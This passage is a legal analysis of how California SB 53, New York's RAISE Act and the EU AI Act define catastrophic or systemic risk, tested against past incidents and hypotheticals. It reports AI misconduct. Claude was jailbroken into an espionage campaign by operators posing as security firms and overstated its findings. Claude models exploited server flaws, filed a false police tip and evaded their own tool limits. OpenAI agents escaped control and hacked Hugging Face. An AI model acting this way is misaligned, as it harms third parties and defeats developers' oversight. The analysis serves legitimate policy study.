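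The campaign probably fell outside the statutory definition on conduct as well, because the human oversight appears to have been "meaningful", although a court could reasonably disagree. Anthropic's report could support either side, since it refers to "minimal human oversight" but also gives the humans "strategic supervisory roles". The operators picked the targets and approved the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Claude also sometimes overstated its findings or invented credentials that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. Those checks make the human role look like more than a formality.

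The evasion category doesn't help the state much, because Claude did what its users asked. The operators got around Anthropic's rules by persuading Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms.

The attackers kept people involved partly by choice. A later group could give a similar model the same tools and remove the approval steps, and the conduct would then meet the definition. A developer assessing risk therefore can't treat the September operators' caution as a property of the model.

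### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

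Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

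These cases fall far below the fifty-person and billion-dollar line, since nothing suggests that anyone was hurt or that the losses were more than trivial. The false tip also doesn't meet the definition's conduct requirement, because lying to the police is not one of the listed crimes, and filling in web pages was close to what the model had been asked to do. If Haiku was trained with less computation than the compute threshold, it isn't a frontier model and the definition doesn't cover it anyway.

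The other behaviours fit the list better. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw could be a cyberattack, though the acts don't define that term. Getting around the limits of a tool the developer provided looks at least a little like evading the developer's control. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

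That compares awkwardly with some earlier incidents that Anthropic considers much more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Those were real intrusions, but a model that attacks what it has been told is a simulated target is arguably following instructions, so the milder October behaviour may be the better example of evasion.

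It is still arguable whether the October cases are evidence of a catastrophic *risk*. The state would have to identify a setting where the same behavior could foreseeably hurt more than fifty people or destroy a billion dollars of property, such as a model with access to industrial controls that works around a safety lock to finish its task. It would also have to show that the risk was material. A false tip in a spam folder is weak evidence of that, much weaker than repeated workarounds would be from a model that companies are about to connect to dangerous equipment.

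The conduct in OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face came closer to the statutory definition than the conduct in either Anthropic case. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to KQED, the models had been told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. That looks like both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and it falls short of the definition only because the harm was too small.

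The attack did not meet SB 53's separate reporting triggers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the breakouts Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later didn't either. Not meeting those triggers doesn't settle whether a model that behaves this way poses a catastrophic risk.

### Results

For events that did not involve AI, the table assumes that a frontier model carried out or enabled the act. "Inside" and "outside" refer to the harm that actually occurred.

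| Event | Casualties or losses | Conduct type | Result | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 14 deaths; 54 critical or severe cases | Chemical weapon | Inside | Serious injuries |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths among 22 cases; about $320 million in cleaning | Biological weapon | Probably outside | Size of harm |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | Cyberattack | Outside | Human direction |
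| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Accident | Outside | No listed conduct |
| Jaguar Land Rover hack, 2025 | About $2.5 billion, mostly lost production | Cyberattack | Outside; arguable if a model acted alone | Human direction, then the meaning of property damage |
| OneCoin, 2014–2016 | More than $4 billion from 3.5 million victims | Theft by false pretense | Probably outside, even if a model acted alone | Single incident |
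| Bybit theft, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Theft | Outside; inside if a model acted alone | Human direction |
| Claude Code espionage, 2025 | No reported casualties or loss figure | Cyberattack | Outside | Size of harm; oversight arguable |
| Claude's actions on websites, reported 2026 | Minimal | Possible cyberattack or evasion of control | Outside | Size of harm |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | No known harm near the line | Cyberattack and evasion of control | Outside | Size of harm |

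## How far the state definition limits a developer's choice of threshold

Both states impose a short duty that determines whether a developer has to plan for events like these. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate text lists the same subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

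Neither act specifies where a developer must set a threshold. A developer could use a score on a virology exam, the success rate of novices in a laboratory trial or a description in words, and could set any of these high or low.

The choice of threshold affects safeguards as well as testing. Another of the ten subjects is how the developer applies mitigations, which the acts base on the results of the threshold assessments. If no model reaches a threshold, the framework may never require a safeguard.

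### Harms too small to meet the definition

This duty does not require developers to set thresholds for harms that stay at or below fifty victims and a billion dollars. The required thresholds are for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term includes the severity limits. If the worst a model could do is help someone poison a dozen people, its developer does not have to set a threshold for that ability.

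The "could do nothing worse" condition is hard to meet, though, because a capability threshold describes an ability, and few abilities have a fixed limit on how many people they could be used to kill. Advice that helps a poisoner make twelve doses may work equally well for twelve hundred. A developer that wants to rely on the smaller number needs some reason to think the ability wouldn't scale.

A developer can also voluntarily set thresholds for smaller harms, as many companies did before any law required a framework. It is unclear whether the state could enforce them. Both acts penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, but they define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The developer could argue that a promise about smaller harms isn't part of the framework, even if it appears in the same document. The state would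 reply that the developer published the whole document as its framework and must comply with all of it. A cautious developer might avoid this dispute by moving the extra promises to a separate policy.

### Incident reports after a single injury

The duty to report incidents can start with one injured person, and it binds every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

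- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

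The reporting triggers for stolen weights and loss of control have no minimum number of victims, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. If a model escaped its developer's control, took over a warehouse robot and broke one worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours in either state to tell the police or another suitable authority.

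Plenty of harm below the line still goes unreported under these rules. The dinner poisoning would not count, because nobody stole the model's weights and the model did what its user asked. If a runaway model destroyed $900 million of data, the developer would not have to report it on account of the loss, since property damage isn't enough for either of the low triggers. (The Labor Code version of the definition, which protects whistleblowers, does count property damage after a theft of weights.)

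The Hugging Face attack fell into this gap, and Pho reports that Wiener thinks it was a mistake not to enact the broader SB 1047. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", so an earlier draft may have covered an escape that injured nobody.

Because of these low triggers, a framework that ignored every event with fewer than fifty-one victims would be incomplete, since "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" is another of the ten subjects it must cover. The developer needs a procedure for incidents like the broken wrist, even though it doesn't need a capability threshold for them.

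Existing law still applies to smaller harms. The families of the dinner guests could sue for negligence, for example, and the developer couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its framework covers only larger disasters.

### Harms above the line that a threshold leaves out

The railway station case is harder. The developer's only threshold for chemical weapons was the ability to help someone kill a thousand people, and its model could help someone kill two hundred. The risk meets the definition, assuming the other elements are present, but the framework doesn't cover it.

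#### The case that the framework is defective

Both acts penalise a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". The Attorney General could argue that a document complies only if it meets the act's definition of a frontier AI framework, which includes having protocols for managing catastrophic risks. This developer's document has protocols for only the largest of those risks. It has none for attacks that would kill between 51 and 999 people, which the act also defines as catastrophic risks.

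The wording of the threshold duty also supports the state's case. The developer must use its thresholds "to identify and assess" whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A single threshold at a thousand deaths, about twenty times the statutory minimum, fails to do this because it would miss a model that could help kill two hundred people. The acts allow "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a tier at a thousand deaths would be acceptable if there were a lower one as well, but this developer has no lower tier.

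A court might also consider the purpose of SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A framework that skips most of the range the legislature defined would produce no evidence about the risks in the skipped part. California's instruction to construe the act liberally also weighs against such a framework.

The fifty-person figure would still serve a purpose if developers could replace it with their own when setting thresholds, because it also determines which statements about risk are false, which harms count as a critical safety incident and which employees can claim whistleblower protection.

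#### The case that the developer is free to choose

The developer would first argue that California requires it to describe how it "approaches" defining thresholds, and that it has done so by defining them at a thousand deaths. The clause refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests that the developer chooses the thresholds and the law requires it to disclose them. On this reading, "compliant" means only that the document addresses all ten subjects.

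The acts also don't require thresholds to be reasonable, mitigations to be sufficient, or the remaining risk to be low. Legislators in both states considered language of that kind, but the final acts omit it.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, did not let a large developer release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required the developer's written protocol to set out reasonable protections against that harm. A developer could therefore have followed its own protocol fully and still broken the law by releasing a model that created such a risk. The revising bill replaced the whole article with one that contains neither the prohibition nor the requirement of reasonable protections.

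California took longer to reach the same point. The vetoed SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 contains no such ban. Its drafters also dropped the July 2025 requirement to explain excluded models, which would have made this developer justify the gap in writing.

A company facing a penalty could also argue that it had no fair warning. If legislators had wanted every threshold to start at fifty-one deaths, they could easily have said so. A developer that reads "describes how" has little reason to expect a court to reject the approach it describes.

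#### Which argument is better

The deleted ban is good evidence that neither state forbids a developer to release a dangerous model, but weaker evidence about what a framework has to cover. Legislators could have let companies decide whether their safeguards are adequate while still expecting each company to address the full range of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer whose framework covered only some of those risks would break the law, even though the law doesn't ban the release of dangerous models.

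That reading seems to fit the text and the history most naturally. A court would probably find it hard to accept a framework that did not cover harms causing 51 to 999 deaths at all, because the definition of a framework has to mean something. It would probably also be reluctant to tell a developer how capable a model must be before it could pose such a risk, because the acts leave that technical judgement to the company.

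The developer in the station example could therefore improve its position considerably without lowering its threshold. For example, it could explain that it had considered attacks that would kill about two hundred people and concluded that models below its threshold would not materially contribute to them, because the difficult steps are the same at either scale. That conclusion might be wrong, but the framework would then describe an approach to the whole class of risks. The state would have to challenge the developer's reasoning, and the acts give it no obvious standard for doing so.

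New York's wording makes silence riskier. A single sentence announcing a threshold might pass as a description of how a company "approaches" the subject, but it is hardly a description "in detail", and a company that has ignored the subject would have difficulty describing how it handles it. The statute also expressly allows New York's new office to consider having developers send it their frameworks, which would give officials a reason to read them.

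No court has ruled on whether a framework can fail to comply because its thresholds omit certain harms, how much explanation would remedy the omission, or how much weight to give the deleted provisions.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

A developer with a high threshold could also break the law through what it publishes about its test results. When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Both acts prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about its management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

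Suppose the company in the station example tests only whether its large model could help someone kill a thousand people, finds that it could not, and announces that the model poses no catastrophic risk. In a report that the statute requires, readers would naturally give "catastrophic risk" its statutory meaning, and in that sense the announcement is false. Even if later tests showed that the model couldn't help kill fifty people either, the announcement might have been misleading, because it implied that the company had already tested for harm on that scale.

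The company could avoid the problem by writing more exactly, for example, "the model did not reach our threshold for attacks that kill a thousand people or more". That sentence would be true, and an attentive reader could see that it leaves out smaller attacks. The prohibition therefore puts pressure on a developer to be open about a high threshold, but it can't make the developer adopt a lower one. Being open also carries a risk, because the Attorney General can read the same sentence and ask whether the framework behind it complies with the law.

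#### The good-faith exception

Both acts exempt a developer whose statement was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances". The analysis for the California State Assembly committee lists this exception among the late amendments that narrowed the bill.

The developer has to satisfy both parts. If it tested for attacks on the scale of two hundred deaths, got ambiguous results and honestly judged the risk too remote to be material, it should be safe from penalty even if that judgement turns out to be wrong. The drafters presumably had such cases in mind, since an act that punished every mistaken forecast would discourage companies from publishing forecasts.

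A company that never tested in that range is in a weaker position. It may have sincerely believed its announcement, but it would have to explain why it was reasonable to report that a risk was absent without having looked for it. Its best answer would be that it was using its own definition of severe harm, as OpenAI's framework has done with a figure in the thousands. That answer is fairly strong if the company printed its definition next to the claim, but much less convincing if the definition was forty pages away or in a different document, especially for a large company whose lawyers know the statutory meaning.

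Internal messages could be decisive evidence in such a case. If an employee had warned that the tests skipped any harm causing fewer than a thousand deaths, and the company published the announcement unchanged, it would struggle to show good faith.

### Changing a threshold

A developer may change its thresholds at any time. Both acts require it to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Raising the threshold for chemical weapons from a hundred deaths to a thousand would surely be material, and lowering it from a thousand to a hundred probably would be too.

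The acts set no test for the justification, and no official has to approve it. A developer could write that its competitors use a higher threshold, or that its old threshold was delaying releases, and it would meet the duty as long as this was true. If the developer gave a scientific reason when its real reason was commercial, the justification could be a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

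Because developers have 30 days to publish a change to their framework, a company could raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have exceeded the old threshold, and publish the change three weeks later. It could argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The state could answer that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, and that the 30 days only give it time to publish the change. The statutes don't settle which reading is correct, so anyone checking a release against a framework should keep dated copies of the framework.

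Developers can also redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer might plausibly redact a detailed biological threshold, because a list of the steps a model can't yet help with would help an attacker.

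### Penalties and who can sue

The two states enforce almost the same duties with somewhat different penalties and deadlines.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the act creates no private right to sue |
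| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
| No current disclosure statement on file | No such duty | $1,000 a day, imposed by the office |

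In both states the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. The maximums were higher in earlier versions, at $10 million in California until the late amendments and at $10 million and $30 million in New York's June 2025 bill.

Neither act defines what counts as a single violation, which could matter more than the stated penalty. A framework with a defective threshold might count as one violation, or as one for every model the developer releases under it.

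The penalty clauses also cover only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but neither clause penalizes them for failing to do so.

These clauses also do not let a court order a developer to lower a threshold or withhold a model. California's Attorney General could try to get such an order under the state's unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. A breach of SB 53 could count as one. New York's Attorney General has a similar power over businesses that repeatedly break the law.

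Private plaintiffs might also be able to use California's unfair competition law. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but the statute doesn't expressly bar others from seeking an injunction. California courts have often let private parties use the unfair competition law to enforce statutes that give them no right to sue. But a plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, which would be hard to show for a threshold in a policy document.

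### Enforcement in 2026

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under the act, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about the meaning of a threshold. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving once it reached that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

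OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Neither this accusation nor the group's complaint about missing risk assessments appears to have led to a penalty.

The dispute shows how a duty to comply with a framework can encourage vague wording. If OpenAI had written plainly that high cybersecurity capability was enough to require the safeguards, it would have had no obvious defence. A developer that wants to limit its legal exposure has an incentive to attach conditions to its thresholds, or to word them loosely enough to choose an interpretation later. The false-statement rule discourages this only slightly, because an ambiguous commitment is hard to prove false.

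After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He announced a lawsuit against the company on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

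The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The alleged conduct closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance law.

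A prosecutor might prefer nuisance or unfair competition law for practical reasons. Nuisance law lets the state ask a court to order the danger removed. Unfair competition law lets the state challenge a statement that is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the statement concerned catastrophic risk, and SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't apply. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of people a practice affected, so the total could easily exceed $1 million.

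The complaint also shows how little developers must report under the incident rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets another trigger, such as deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. Bonta's office learned the number through an investigation and accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53 itself gives the state no express power to demand a developer's test results.

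Private groups have also sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. The incidents it cites include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. None of these is known to have come close to fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so the suit is an example of the legal exposure developers still face for harm too small to meet the state definition. The defendants will probably question whether the nonprofits lost any money or property themselves.

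Both lawsuits were weeks old in early December 2026, and neither seems likely to produce a ruling on what a capability threshold must cover. Newsom has ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The governor can give agencies such orders, but he can't add a standard of adequacy to SB 53 without the legislature.

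## Systemic risk in the EU, which has no casualty or damage figure

Neither state act requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate, but EU law comes closer. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and providers that sign the EU Code must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. However, the EU sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for a risk to count as systemic.

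### The definition in Article 3(65)

The Act's official definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, include a single sentence on systemic risk. It requires all of the following:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a "significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, whether that harm has happened or is only reasonably foreseeable.
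3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products.

Unlike the US state laws, the EU definition of systemic risk does not require harm to come from a single incident or from listed kinds of conduct. A risk can be systemic whether a person or a model would carry out the harmful act, and whether the losses would come all at once or in many small amounts.

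#### Capabilities at the frontier

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its kind. This threshold therefore rises whenever someone builds a more capable model. A European Commission Q&A describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact.

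Suppose only three models can guide a beginner through making a certain toxin, and three years later hundreds of small, cheap models can do it too. The provider of a small model could argue that the risk no longer meets the EU definition because it is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though the toxin is as deadly as before. The Commission would presumably answer that the small model has an equivalent impact. A developer couldn't make the same argument under the state definition, because its severity line and compute threshold stay fixed as the most advanced models improve.

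A model can also be highly capable without being dangerous. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model counts as systemically risky only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a risk of the kind Article 3(65) describes. The paper notes that Article 51, which determines which models face the stricter duties, seems to require only the capabilities. On that reading, even a model with near-perfect safeguards would qualify. Article 52 partly supports the paper's view, since it lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities.

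#### Impact on the Union market

Systemic risk under the Act probably isn't limited to risks with commercial effects. Recital 110 gives negative effects on democratic processes as an example, and the words "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole" in the definition would add very little if only commercial effects counted. Read literally, however, the definition requires every systemic risk to affect the Union market and counts harm to health or rights only as a cause of that effect. A provider could therefore argue that a disinformation campaign in a mayoral election is not a systemic risk because it does not affect the market.

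The part about reach doesn't mention harm, and a popular model could have a large impact on the market simply because many businesses use it. But Article 3(2) defines "risk" as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so popularity without any prospect of harm isn't enough for systemic risk.

The state definition covers victims anywhere in the world, while the EU definition concerns effects in the Union. This difference should rarely change a capability threshold, since a model that can help someone attack a station in Chicago can also help someone attack one in Lyon.

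#### Probability and severity together

The state definition excludes any harm that could never reach its minimum severity, however likely that harm is. Article 3(2) sets no minimum, so a high probability can make up for a lower severity.

Suppose one model creates a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another contributes each year to ten separate poisonings across Europe that kill one person each. Multiplying probability by severity gives an average of ten deaths a year for each model. Both could pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, but only the first could meet the state definition, and only if the risk is material.

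But the Act doesn't require multiplying probability by severity. The word "combination" allows giving a rare disaster more weight than its average harm alone would give it, as many regulators do. Nobody has ruled on whether ten deaths a year, in a Union of about 450 million people, would be a "significant" impact.

### What the EU Code adds

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article doesn't mention capability thresholds, which come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

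Signatories must assess four specified risks for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory can't exclude one of these risks on the ground that it isn't systemic. It also has to look for other systemic risks, and the EU Code lists many areas to consider, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, economic security, the environment and animal welfare.

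#### Tiers and their justification

For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define systemic risk tiers, which are capability thresholds tied to a level of systemic risk. The tiers must be "appropriate" and measurable. The signatory must define them by what the model can do, but may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

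A provider must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. If its highest cyber tier is the ability to break into a poorly defended business network, and its new model can do that, the provider has to describe a higher tier before it can say how it will treat the next model.

The signatory must then justify how using the tiers "ensures" that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The state acts have no equivalent requirement. The developer in the railway station example could tell California that it had described its approach, but as a signatory of the EU Code it would have to explain why a model that can help kill two hundred people poses an acceptable risk.

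#### The safety margin

A signatory must leave a safety margin when it compares a model with its tiers. The margin must account for the possibilities that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated what it can do, and that people get around the safeguards.

Suppose a provider decides that a model reaches its biological tier when 40 percent of beginners can complete a set of laboratory tasks with the model's help. In the tests, 33 percent succeed. The testers think better prompting could add five points, and updates planned for the next six months could add another five. That brings the estimate to 43 percent, so the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier, even though its measured score is lower.

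The EU Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size. A provider that expected no gain from better prompting would set a smaller margin than one that expected some.

#### Forecasts

The provider must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A range of dates or a probability distribution is enough, but the provider has to give its assumptions and explain its uncertainty.

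This makes a very high tier harder to defend. A provider whose next tier is the ability to run an entire weapons programme unaided might have to forecast that its models won't reach that tier until 2040. Officials could then ask why it plans no new safeguards before that date and compare its forecast with those of its competitors.

#### The decision to proceed

A signatory to the EU Code may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict access, hold back or withdraw the model if necessary, and then assess the risks again. New York's legislature deleted a similar rule, which banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Under the EU Code, however, the signatory judges its own model first.

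Before release, the signatory must send the AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion in detail and states the safety margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. It must also send the office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, the public gets the framework with some redactions, but no official automatically receives the complete version.

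### What a framework built to the state definition would miss

Suppose a developer writes its framework for California and New York. Its thresholds cover only the conduct that the state definition lists, and only harm above the severity line. The developer then signs the EU Code and sends the AI Office the same document.

#### Manipulation

In tests, the developer's model changes people's political opinions far more effectively than a human canvasser. A campaign could use it to hold personal conversations with four million voters in the week before an election, telling each one the false story most likely to keep them from voting. This would cause no deaths or property damage, and lying to voters isn't on the states' list of conduct, so the framework has no threshold for this ability.

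The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks and requires developers to set measurable tiers for it, so a developer without such tiers has a gap under the Code. The requirement applies even though manipulation is hard to measure. People who change their answer on a questionnaire may still vote as they always have.

#### Cyberattacks that people direct

An attack like NotPetya falls outside the state definition if people direct it, however much damage it causes. The EU Code's definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for people to carry out. The developer would therefore need a tier for uplift, the extra ability the model gives a human attacker, as well as for what the model can do alone.

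The kind of loss also matters less in the EU than in California. If hackers stopped production at a German carmaker for five weeks, the lost sales might not count as property damage under California's law. They would clearly affect the Union market, though one company's losses might not be large enough for the effect to be significant.

#### Losses that build up

A model that ran a fraud like OneCoin would probably fall outside the state definition, because millions of small payments are not a single incident. In the EU, the large number of victims would help show that the harm can spread at scale. The EU Code lists economic security among the subjects signatories must consider.

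Twelve deaths from poisoning at one dinner party are unlikely to have a significant impact on the Union market. But anyone with access to the model could get the same advice, so the provider would have to consider how many people might use it, and how often, before calling the risk minor.

#### Harm to rights

Suppose a model can use writing style to identify the people behind millions of anonymous accounts, including whistleblowers and people hiding from violent partners. Some of them might be physically harmed, but the main harm is the loss of privacy, which the state definition doesn't cover.

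Privacy isn't one of the four specified risks, so the signatory has more freedom, but it must still consider the risk and decide whether it is systemic. If it is, the signatory must set tiers or other criteria for it. A developer that had never looked for the relevant ability in its model would have no basis for that decision.

#### Incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents, a term that Article 3(49) defines to include the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines in the EU Code depend on the kind of harm:

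| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the EU, a signatory would have to report the runaway model that destroyed $900 million of data, even though that incident would not meet California's low injury triggers.

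The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so it might have required a report within five days even though nobody was hurt. OpenAI could object that Article 3(63) excludes models in "research, development or prototyping" that are not yet on the market. The EU Code weakens this objection for signatories, because its duties cover a model's whole life, including development before release.

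That exclusion makes the EU definition narrower in this respect than the American one, because California and New York expressly cover models that a company only uses or stores. If a company trained a dangerous model and never offered it to anyone in Europe, directly or inside a product, the AI Act might not apply to that model.

### How much the provider still decides

The case against relying on these rules is that most of their important words have no fixed meaning. The Act doesn't define "significant". The EU Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but that is little help to a provider deciding where to set a tier.

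Its other standards depend partly on the industry. The glossary that the European Commission published with the chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. If every large provider set its biological tier at roughly the same high level, a signatory could point to the others to defend its own. Officials could reply that agreement among competitors doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

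The most serious gap in the EU Code is that it sets no acceptable level of risk. One signatory could tolerate a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a mass-casualty attack, and another only one in a million. Both could define measurable tiers, add a margin and explain their reasoning. The AI Office could reject the first company's explanation as unconvincing, but it would have no published figure to cite in doing so.

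A signatory has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a figure. Two companies could use that word for very different risks, and a reader would have no way to tell.

A document can also have all the right headings but little substance. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a sample framework drawn mainly from the EU Code and partly from SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

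Despite these weaknesses, the EU rules differ from the state acts. A signatory has to put its reasons in writing for a regulator that can demand more evidence, and the EU Code calls for its provisions to be interpreted in light of their purpose and for a precautionary approach where the science is incomplete. An evasive justification is therefore riskier under the EU rules than under California's, but the provider still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

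### Attempts to measure systemic risk

The compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations in EU law measures only training. It is one of several figures in that law that a reader might mistake for a minimum severity of harm. The European Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review", so the set of models under the stricter duties may change without any change to the definition of harm.

The Act also takes account of a model's reach. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it can presume under Annex XIII that the model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A harmless translation model could meet that test while a dangerous model with a few hundred customers does not.

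Recital 110 comes closest to giving a scale of harm when it mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction and affects "up to an entire city". The phrase suggests that legislators had large-scale harm in mind, but it is an example rather than a minimum, and a provider can't derive a number of victims from it.

The EU Code includes, as one possible format, a table that pairs a percentage chance with an amount of damage in euros. The example entries are "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage", and the signatory fills in the figures.

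The drafters also listed features that make a risk more likely to be systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities or reach, it unfolds quickly, it sets off other harms, it is hard to reverse, or a few people can cause disproportionate damage. A pandemic pathogen has nearly all of these features. The list helps rank risks, but it has no scores or weights, so two careful assessors could rank the same risks differently.

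The Digital Services Act, an older EU law on online platforms, also sets no casualty or damage figure for systemic risk. It applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union and names the kinds of systemic risk they must assess. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026) treats the management of systemic risk as a pattern across the Union's digital laws, including this one.

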